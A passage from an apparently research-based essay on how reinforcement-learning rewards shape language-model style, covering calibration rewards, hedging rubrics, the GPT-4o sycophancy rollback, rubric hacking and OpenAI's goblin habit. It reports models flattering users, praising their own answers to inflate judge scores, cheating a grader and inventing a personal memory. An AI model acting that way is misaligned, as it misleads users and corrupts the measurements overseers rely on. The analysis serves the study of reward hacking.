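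| Correctness, then a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Results were similar on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it, while calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The model trained only on correctness seems to have ended up stating 100% confidence in every answer. A model that does this has a Brier score and a calibration error that both equal its error rate. On HotpotQA, this model's error rate was 37%, and both scores were 0.37. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

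A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error near zero on HotpotQA and a Brier score of about 0.24. The model trained with the Brier term scored 0.21, so its confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much.

Prompting alone improved calibration much less than the reward did. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier term was less effective on unfamiliar questions, where the average calibration error was still 0.21. The model trained with it could also be highly confident in contradictory answers to the same question.

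The separate classifier did nearly as well on HotpotQA. It was a second language model trained to judge the finished policy's answers, so the policy's reward did not change. This avoids creating a new optimum for the policy, but developers have to train and run two large models.

Che and colleagues tested a related method on the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse into refusal. During training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered every question, and its reward combined correctness, with a weight of 2, and a Brier score on its confidence. The researchers applied a confidence threshold only after training, withholding answers that fell below it. Coverage, the share of answerable questions that the system answered, rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

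This lets developers set a different threshold for each use without retraining the model. However, the experiment took the confidence from a small readout of the model's internal state, so it did not test whether the model could state the same confidence in words.

### What a stated probability leaves out

A proper scoring rule needs a claim that can be marked right or wrong, but it does nothing to make that claim specific. Suppose a model can answer a date question with "1867", which has a 60% chance of being right, or "in the 1860s", which has a 90% chance. If the grader accepts either form, the reward of p² gives 0.36 for the exact year and 0.81 for the decade. The vague answer would also score higher under a plain correctness reward, but by 0.30 instead of 0.45.

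Damani and colleagues largely avoided this problem by requiring an exact text match on HotpotQA and training on mathematics problems with numerical answers. A language model grading longer answers may be more lenient. Che and colleagues warn that the incentive for honesty weakens as a judge gives more credit to hedged text, and they limit their claims to answers a program can grade.

Verbal hedges are even harder to score, because developers would have to decide what probability a word like "probably" represents, and readers might understand it differently. A single probability also doesn't show which part of a long explanation is doubtful. A model could be well calibrated about its final answer and still add unhelpful caveats, unless another part of the reward discouraged them.

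### Rubrics that favour confident answers

Developers sometimes discourage hedging because they want direct answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model used written rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses, and training used these comparisons as a reward.

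The core criteria favour concise and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Two stricter rules are intended to prevent reward hacking, in which a response impresses the judge without being more useful. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good or how it met the request.

Moonshot's researchers warn that the rubrics may also favour confident answers to ambiguous questions, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They say the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging such as "this may not be accurate", and the clarity criterion rewards a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. They do not report how large this effect is.

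The two printed rules are narrower than this description. Neither mentions hedging, and a ban on praising one's own response does not obviously cover a warning that the response may be wrong. The judge model may have applied the rules more broadly than their wording required, or the researchers may have intended broader rules.

A judge that penalizes every hedge creates the opposite incentive from a hedging bonus. Removing "I may be wrong" raises the reward by the same amount whether the answer has a 10% or a 99% chance of being right. A more capable judge might not help, because it would apply the same rule more reliably. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that, in medical and scientific tasks, stronger judges reduced exploitation but did not prevent it when the rubric left out important kinds of failure.

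A better rule would penalize only unwarranted doubt, but the judge would then have to distinguish it from warranted doubt. Moonshot already updated its judge during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Those results could in principle help the judge make this distinction on similar questions, but a request for advice or an opinion may have no correct answer to check the model's confidence against.

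## Rewards for politeness, praise and user approval

Developers have deliberately rewarded cheerful language, empathy and user approval, and some of the resulting models repeated themselves, flattered people or praised their own answers. A compliment at the start of an answer has almost no effect on its accuracy, so training can make a model more flattering without changing the scores that developers watch most closely.

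### Why tone is cheap to change

A model can add "That's a great question" to an answer of several hundred tokens without changing the rest. The correctness reward is then the same with or without the compliment, so even a small bonus for warmth makes the version with the compliment score higher. A bonus for brevity can conflict with the correctness reward, because a model that cuts its reasoning may get the answer wrong.

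The KL penalty offers little resistance either. For a whole response, it is the sum of the penalties for each choice of token, so a policy that changes only its opening pays only for the opening. Suppose the reference model begins 2% of its answers with a compliment, and a compliment adds b to the reward. Under the optimal policy, the odds that an answer opens with one are

$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b}{\beta}\right)$$

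Half of all answers begin with a compliment once the bonus b reaches β ln 49, or about 3.9β, where β is the KL coefficient. That bonus is about 0.16 with the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and about 0.004 with the 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*. A correct answer might earn 1 in the same reward.

A compliment, like blank-line padding, can go in the answer to almost any question, so nearly every prompt can reinforce it during training. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because these traits still affect the score after developers compress a complicated preference into a single number.

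Agreeing with a user that a bad plan is good changes an answer more than a polite opening does, because it alters the substance. A program can't check advice about a plan the way it checks a sum, and often the only judgment comes from the user, who may have hoped to hear that the plan was good.

### Chatbots rewarded for sounding positive

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) put more than 40 chatbots online, collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and replies, and trained new chatbots on this fixed collection. Some rewards measured the chatbot's own behaviour, such as how positive its words were or whether it asked questions. Others measured the user's reaction, such as laughter or positive sentiment. The researchers also used users' up and down votes on individual replies as a reward.

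Training maximized the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from a language model, so c had the same role as β. Without the KL penalty, a chatbot rewarded for asking questions produced only questions, and every turn was as long as the system allowed. Much of its output was barely English, including "where did you say to me?". Some of that failure comes from learning on stored conversations, because the algorithm can wildly overestimate the reward for text outside that data.

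With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible sentences, such as a greeting that wished the user a great day.

The penalty did not prevent repetition. On a seven-point scale, people rated the diversity of a chatbot's conversation at 1.15 without the penalty and 2.65 with it, compared with 4.05 for the original language model.

Jaques and colleagues also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, all with the KL penalty, and recruited 80 people to talk to them. The table gives average ratings for some of these chatbots. The total adds fluency and relatedness to the three ratings shown. The last two columns are standardized scores for votes and for how positively people reacted in their own messages.

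| Reward | Quality | Diversity | Empathy | Total | Votes | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (language model) | 2.65 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Less repetition | 2.48 | 2.95 | 3.65 | 15.48 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Users' votes | 2.53 | 2.88 | 3.30 | 14.53 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| User's positive sentiment | 2.60 | 2.90 | 3.23 | 14.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Asking questions | 2.43 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 14.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
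| Own positive sentiment | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

The chatbot rewarded for its own positive words used more of them, but people rated it worst. Its total score was the only one in the table clearly below the original model's, given margins of error of about two points, and it scored barely higher than the original on empathy. Yet people responded to it more positively than to any other chatbot trained on a single reward. People tend to respond kindly to kindness, even in a dull conversation, so a developer who tracked only the mood of users' messages would have picked the chatbot that people rated worst.

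Jaques and colleagues suspect that their chatbots became repetitive because the data was limited and training settled on a few kinds of conversation that had scored well. A reward for positive words probably made this worse, since a cheerful phrase fits into nearly any conversation.

The chatbot trained on votes did not win more votes than the others, and it scored below the original model. The researchers blame sparse data, because users seldom voted.

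### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits the quirks of the people judging it instead of improving its responses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

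OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), describes the update as an attempt to improve the model's default personality, and says the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second (2 May) gives more detail and a more cautious account of the cause.

OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals, for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift toward sycophancy because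 users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Adding a reward signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.3, and two separate changes each favour the flattering reply by 0.2. The candid reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but the flattering reply leads by 0.1 when both are applied. Changes could therefore pass separate tests and fail in combination. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

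The thumbs signal rewarded user approval. OpenAI had a good reason to want it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may give one to a useful answer or a pleasant one, and the pleasant answer is often easier to produce.

OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs signal, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its tests did not stop the release. It inferred the cause, and calls its account an early assessment. Neither post compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal. Returning to the earlier version doesn't isolate the signal's effect either, because that reversed all the changes at once. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is therefore better evidence about testing than about the effect of a particular reward.

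Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy specifically. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but those tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in a test that measured approval.

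Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers were told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers than to the testers' impressions and decided to release the model, a decision it later called wrong.

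The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the changes that followed concern testing. OpenAI said it might block a release over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's impressions. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce subtle updates and list their known limitations.

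OpenAI's earlier post included a change to the reward itself, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret advice they liked at first. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and the post does not explain how OpenAI would calculate it. The post also promised a choice of default personalities, and OpenAI later used a separate reward for one called "Nerdy".

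### Praise for the question and for the answer

Developers can avoid relying on users' approval by writing rubrics that list what a good answer should do and having a language model score responses on each criterion, but flattery has appeared under this system too. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used more than 10,000 rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, partly on creative writing and empathetic conversation. One rubric scored how well a response formed a genuine connection with the user and matched the user's emotional state.

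In early training runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and its reward rose without any real improvement. The researchers sorted rollouts with abnormally high rewards into recurring patterns. They based their defence on two of these, in which the model complimented the user's question at the start of a response or praised its own work, for example by describing the response as well structured and comprehensive. Moonshot's rubrics for Kimi K2 prohibit both.

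Self-praise probably works because the judge scores the response and its claims about itself together. A sentence asserting that the response is well structured may raise the score for structure, and writing that sentence is much easier than organizing the material.

Huang and colleagues then wrote a defensive rubric and used it in all later stages of training. Under this rubric, a language model isolates the first sentence of a response and checks whether it praises the question. "This is a great question" counts, but a remark that artificial intelligence is an interesting field does not, because it praises the subject. The model also searches the whole text for favourable comments about the response itself, including closing notes about its accuracy or sources. A response with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits.

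A penalty that sets the reward to zero reverses the incentive to include praise. If a compliment would have added 0.05 to an answer worth 0.8, including it now loses the model 0.8. But the penalty only works if some rollouts in a GRPO group omit the praise. If every rollout opens with it, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The researchers report that training became more stable and could continue for longer, because the defence reduced the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless. This improvement is plausible, but they give no figures for it and do not report how often the model praised questions before or after the defence.

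The rubric is also narrow enough for a model to exploit. It treats the first sentence as finished at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break, so "Hello!" followed by a compliment would pass. A compliment to the user rather than to the question would also pass. Yet a model that notes that its answer follows the latest medical guidelines would lose its entire reward, even though the note might be useful to a reader. Huang and colleagues call the check a deterministic filter, but the version they print is a prompt for a language model, whose verdicts may vary.

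### What a warmer style cost

Rewarding empathy still weakened instruction following after the compliments were removed. When Huang and colleagues trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics, scores fell by 5.9 points on IFEval and 6.0 on Collie, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. Training only on instruction-following rubrics lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points.

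They trained their final model to follow instructions first, then to improve its creativity and empathy. Its EQ-Bench3 score rose from 73.4 to 79.6 and its Collie score from 35.8 to 40.3, while IFEval fell by only 1.9 points. So the reward improved the trait, at least on the benchmark, and the order of training seems to have limited the damage. General abilities survived on average, as the paper says, but the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 63.8 to 59.4.

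*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the published model separately and found a similar pattern. The model did better than the original Qwen model on several open-ended tests and worse on two instruction-following tests, IFEval and IFBench. Neither set of results shows which rubrics were responsible.

One of the paper's examples shows a problem that these benchmarks could miss. A style rubric asked for plain, restrained storytelling and treated any hint of artificiality as a serious failure. When a user asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with numb fingers and a body that was "a symphony of ache".

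Huang and colleagues present this as a more human style with less of the usual AI tone. The prose is hardly restrained, but a user who wanted a short story might agree with them. If the user asked sincerely, however, the model answered with an invented memory. The rubric had no criterion for truth, and a judge could easily mark down an honest reminder that the speaker is an AI as artificial.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they scored with the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded covering every point more than it penalized wordiness, factual drift and loss of relevance.

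A stock opening can exploit a reasonable criterion even without flattery. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that begins every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and so satisfies "well-organized" regardless of what the answer contains. Its remedy is to drop a random subset of criteria during training, using the same subset for every rollout of a prompt, which makes any single trick less reliable. But if the score is a weighted sum and each criterion is dropped with the same probability, each criterion's average contribution to the score shrinks by the same factor. The answer with the highest average score therefore stays the same, and any benefit must come from how the model learns.

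*RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the faults in the rubric, and tries to repair them before training starts. Repairing the rubric in advance would have been difficult in the case of opening praise, which Huang and colleagues discovered only by reading a trained model's outputs.

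## OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained using a separate reward for a playful, nerdy style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) reports that this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and that the models began using these words even when users had not chosen the personality. The habit did little harm, but developers rarely describe publicly how a style reward affected a product, especially in conversations where the reward never applied.

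### From a verbal tic to a banned word

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, which is understandable because a rare word can remain rare even after its use nearly triples.

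GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in goblin mentions in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes users who saw the word in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. Employees noticed as soon as they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction not to mention creatures to the tool's prompt. According to Mother Jones' *Sam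 Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. By then, users had collected examples such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

There is some outside evidence for the rise. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena, a website where people compare models, plotted the words in its own traffic and confirmed the trend. That traffic did not include OpenAI's instruction, so it showed how GPT-5.5 behaved without it. The post's own tests found almost no goblins in GPT-5.5's answers, even to a question about fantasy and adventure. However, the tests used only ten attempts per question, most questions asked for a single word, and the model was set to reason at length. Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), a repost of a press report, adds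 that Arena found the increase most noticeable outside the high-thinking mode.

### Comparing answers to the same task

To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex to compare how the reward signals scored reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs for the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task fixed matters because a question about fantasy games will produce both mentions of goblins and playful answers, whatever the reward favours.

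The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The company does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with the reward favoring creature words in 16. If the reward had no preference and the datasets were independent, it would favor creature words in 16 or more of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. Because OpenAI picked this reward out from several, the probability of seeing such a result by chance is somewhat higher than that, but chance is still not a very good explanation.

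The percentage measures how often the creature words scored higher but not by how much, so a difference of 0.001 would count the same as a difference of 1.

The comparison also cannot show that the word itself raised the reward. Playful answers are more likely to mention goblins, so even a reward that measured playfulness perfectly would favour answers with goblins. A developer could distinguish the effect of the word from that of playfulness by replacing "goblin" in a finished answer with an equally playful image and scoring the answer again. OpenAI reports no such test, although it concludes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures".

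OpenAI has not published the reward or said whether it was a learned model or a written rubric. Mother Jones attributes the preference for creatures to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post does not mention them or explain why creatures earned more reward than other kinds of playfulness. The Nerdy prompt may offer a clue, since it called for playful language and included the statement that the strangeness of the world "must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". A goblin metaphor is both playful and strange, and it can be used for subjects as different as an oven and a spreadsheet.

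### Why this differs from too much playfulness

OpenAI found that a small family of words kept recurring, whereas one would expect too many jokes, digressions and enthusiastic asides if the personality reward had merely been too strong. Its search of GPT-5.5's training data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

At first, the word "goblin" may have been a real instance of the trait. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless and even charming. But a metaphor is charming partly because the reader has not seen it before. A reward that scores one response at a time cannot measure that, so it gives the thousandth goblin the same score as the first. Each answer could look suitably playful while the model as a whole became monotonous, so a developer who rated individual answers might have missed the problem.

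As with opening compliments, scoring goblin jokes slightly higher than other equally playful jokes would have been enough to make the model overuse them. Lowering the weight on the personality reward would weaken this effect but also make the model less playful, which the developer would want only if the model were too playful overall. Here, the developer would do better to correct the measurement so that equally playful jokes score the same.

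### How the habit spread beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the style was spreading, it tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions increased in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, so a bonus given only on Nerdy prompts leaves the optimum for every other prompt unchanged. Unless some other reward also favoured goblins, the ones outside Nerdy prompts were a side effect of training one set of parameters on both kinds of prompt, rather than part of a degenerate optimum. Che and colleagues found the same kind of interference when penalties on hard questions stopped a model from answering easy ones.

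Shared parameters can also explain the equal proportional increases. Suppose "goblin" appears in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of others, and training makes the model three times as likely to use the word in any context. The rates become 3% and 0.03%. A KL penalty would do little to prevent the increase in the other responses. If we consider only whether each response contains the word, the divergence for that increase is about 0.00013, and a coefficient of 0.04 makes the penalty about 0.000005.

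In this example, Nerdy responses mention goblins 100 times as often as other responses, both before and after training. Growth by the same factor in both groups leaves that ratio unchanged, so the growth that OpenAI tracked cannot have concentrated goblins in Nerdy responses. Either the prompt must have encouraged the mentions, or earlier training had already linked goblins to the prompt. OpenAI says that the prompt partly explained the model's quirkiness.

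Another part of training could also explain the equal growth. If it had encouraged whimsical language everywhere, mentions would have risen in much the same way with and without the Nerdy prompt. A direct test would train the same model without the personality reward and count how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI does not report such a test, and it writes that the evidence taken together "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

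Rewarded styles do spread in other systems. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write software tools. Early in training, code split into several helper functions often earned a high reward because it worked better. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helper functions even when none of them matched the function named in the tool's description any longer, so the tool failed.

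### The loop through fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes a second way for the word to spread, through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given text. Developers often use a model's own rollouts as the examples. If the personality reward makes "goblin" more common in rollouts, some rollouts containing the word end up among the examples, and the next model learns it from them. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

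If developers store a rollout that mentions goblins but leave out the Nerdy system prompt that produced it, fine-tuning on that rollout teaches the model to mention goblins when answering ordinary questions, even without the prompt. OpenAI does not say whether this happened.

Copying alone would only keep the word at the rate found in the data. For it to become steadily more common, something has to favour it in each round, such as the original reward or a filter that selects high-scoring rollouts. A KL penalty would do little to stop this increase if each new model, already prone to mentioning goblins, became the reference for its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek replaced the reference model during training, which had the same weakness, but here the change carries over from one product to the next.

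This could explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often even though it never had a Nerdy option. But the model started training before OpenAI had traced the problem, so the personality reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI's figures do not separate the two effects.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation on small open models. They generated answers that all contained the word "goblin" and fine-tuned models on them under different system prompts, without reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments, they trained models under three persona prompts, sometimes after training them on the goblin answers with no system prompt. The table shows how often the models then mentioned goblins.

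| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When models learned to mention goblins only under a persona prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely confined to that prompt. The same happened when the prompt was just the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, under which the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. But when models had already learned to mention goblins in general, further training under a persona prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

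That fits the later part of OpenAI's account, when goblins had already entered the general training data. It fits the earlier part less well. If OpenAI's models behaved like these small ones, a habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt should have appeared only under that prompt. OpenAI's models may behave differently, because fine-tuning on answers that all mention a goblin is very different from rewarding a word that seldom appears.

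Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by how close the model's behaviour under a prompt is to its default. They measured this by comparing the model's internal activations with and without each system prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits learned under prompts closer to the default tended to spread more, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other. If they are right, a developer could estimate before training how likely a personality's habits are to spread, at least compared with those of other personalities.

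### What the repairs could reach

Withdrawing Nerdy removed the prompt under which goblins were most common, but a third of goblin mentions came from other responses. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These two steps address both routes OpenAI describes and are the most convincing of the repairs. But they came too late for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI does not appear to have published counts for later models that would show how well they worked.

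The filter can remove only the words on its list, which came from habits that people had already noticed. If a new personality reward still favours one stock image over fresh ones, the model may converge on an image that is not on the list. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, which suggests that a broad list would also remove useful text.

The instruction in Codex's prompt does not change the trained model. The full text, printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The neighbouring instruction, excerpted in Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins*, banned a stock sentence pattern, so OpenAI was using the prompt to suppress at least one other verbal habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without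 the goblin instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

Instructions of this kind tend to weaken a trained habit without removing it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, then instructed it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

On 5 May, six days after OpenAI's post, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had begun using goblin phrases in a long conversation about a presentation, including "The spreadsheet goblin is still a goblin." The report describes only one writer's conversation. OpenAI mentions the instruction only in connection with Codex, so ChatGPT may not have had it.

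A developer could also try to stop the spread during training. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when it has no system prompt. With s as the training prompt, s₀ as the default one and π₀ as the model before fine-tuning, training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\log\pi(y\mid s,x)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_0,x)\big)$$

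The first term trains the model to show the habit under the training prompt, and the second preserves its original behaviour under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues tested the method with the generic training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", from which habits spread easily. Without the penalty, a small Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With the penalty, it did so in 61.0% and 4.5%. The penalty covered only the default prompt, but it also limited the habit under prompts not used in training.

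The effect of this penalty on a personality learned from a reward is less clear. When Zhao and colleagues used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, it reduced a way of cheating the grader from 49.8% of responses to 0.2%, even under the training prompt. A similar reduction would be a problem for a developer who wants a playful personality, because the playfulness needs to survive under its own prompt. It might survive, because a Nerdy prompt already produces playful answers for the reward to reinforce, whereas the model had to discover the cheat. Even then, the penalty would not stop the model from expressing the personality mainly through goblins.

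All of these repairs depend on someone noticing the habit. The LessWrong post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI noticed this one only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for, and that most such effects, such as a shift in formatting or in how confident a model sounds, will be harder to see. The post also treats OpenAI's account as confirmation that rewards leak between conditions, but the evidence doesn't confirm this without a comparison run. Its point about detection holds even if the cause was different, because OpenAI's audit sorted outputs by whether they contained a particular word, and someone had to suggest that word first.

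## How normalization enlarges small bonuses

Under GRPO, a style bonus can do more than break ties, even if a worried developer makes it small, as most do, at a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which enlarges whatever differences the group contains. When the rollouts are equally good, the bonus is the only difference in their rewards.

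### How the weight cancels

Suppose four rollouts are equally good and two of them earn a style bonus of 0.01. Two rewards are then 0.005 below the group's mean and two are 0.005 above it. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. With a bonus of 0.001, the distances from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, and the advantages are again −1, −1, +1 and +1. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently and gives ±0.87, but also for any size of bonus.)

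In general, if every rollout has quality q and rollout i has trait score tᵢ, its reward is q + wtᵢ and its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{w\,(t_i-\bar t)}{w\,\sigma_t}=\frac{t_i-\bar t}{\sigma_t}$$

where t̄ and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the trait scores. The weight w has disappeared. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but if that constant is one millionth, the bonus has to shrink to two millionths before the advantages fall by half.

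In a group where half of the rollouts are right and half are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so a bonus of 0.01 raises a rollout's advantage by only 0.02. In the tied group, the bonus raises it by 2 relative to rollouts without the bonus, which is a hundred times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts, but within a group it preserves the ranking of the rollouts and the rate at which quality trades against the trait.

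Ties also become more common as training succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For 16 rollouts, this probability is 19% when p is 0.90, 44% at 0.95 and 72% at 0.98. A bonus that hardly mattered early in training can therefore dominate later at the same weight.

A bonus can do harm even when the rollouts in a group are equally good, because the model may learn a habit from these tied groups and apply it elsewhere. Suppose a stylish preamble makes no difference to accuracy on half of the prompts, which are easy, but lowers the chance of a right answer by 0.05 on the other half, which are hard. With a bonus of 0.01, using the preamble everywhere changes the average combined reward by 0.01 − 0.05/2 = −0.015, so the developer's own reward is higher without the preamble.

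Suppose half of the rollouts in each group have the preamble. On easy prompts, their advantage is 2 higher than that of rollouts without it. On hard prompts, it is lower by (0.05 − 0.01)/0.5 = 0.08. If the model learns one habit for all prompts, the average difference is 0.96 in favour of the preamble. Without the division, the differences are +0.01 and −0.04, so training discourages the preamble. The division can therefore train a model towards behaviour that is not an optimum of the reward as written.

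### The KL penalty against a normalized bonus

The KL penalty is the obvious protection against such a habit, but group normalization weakens it. For a prompt on which quality is always tied, let v be the log-odds that a response has the trait, and let v₀ be its value before training. If training uses the original reward, v is higher by w/β under the optimal policy. With w = 0.01 and β = 0.04, the increase is 0.25, which raises the trait's frequency from 2% to 2.6%.

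Under group normalization, the push on v from a group depends only on the share of rollouts with the trait. Call the trait's probability f. When f is close to 1, nearly every mixed group contains a single rollout without the trait, and the average push is (1 − f)√(G − 1). The KL penalty pulls back with a strength of about (1 − f)β(v − v₀). The two balance when

$$v-v_0=\frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{\beta}$$

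With 16 rollouts and the same β, the right-hand side is about 97 instead of 0.25. At 97, practically every response has the trait, regardless of w. Real training would end long before v rose that far, but not because of the KL penalty.

Batch whitening avoids most of this. It divides every reward in the training batch by the same standard deviation σ, so a bonus worth a hundredth of a correct answer stays worth a hundredth of a correct answer in every group. It does change the strength of the KL penalty if that penalty is applied separately. With μ as the batch mean, the objective becomes

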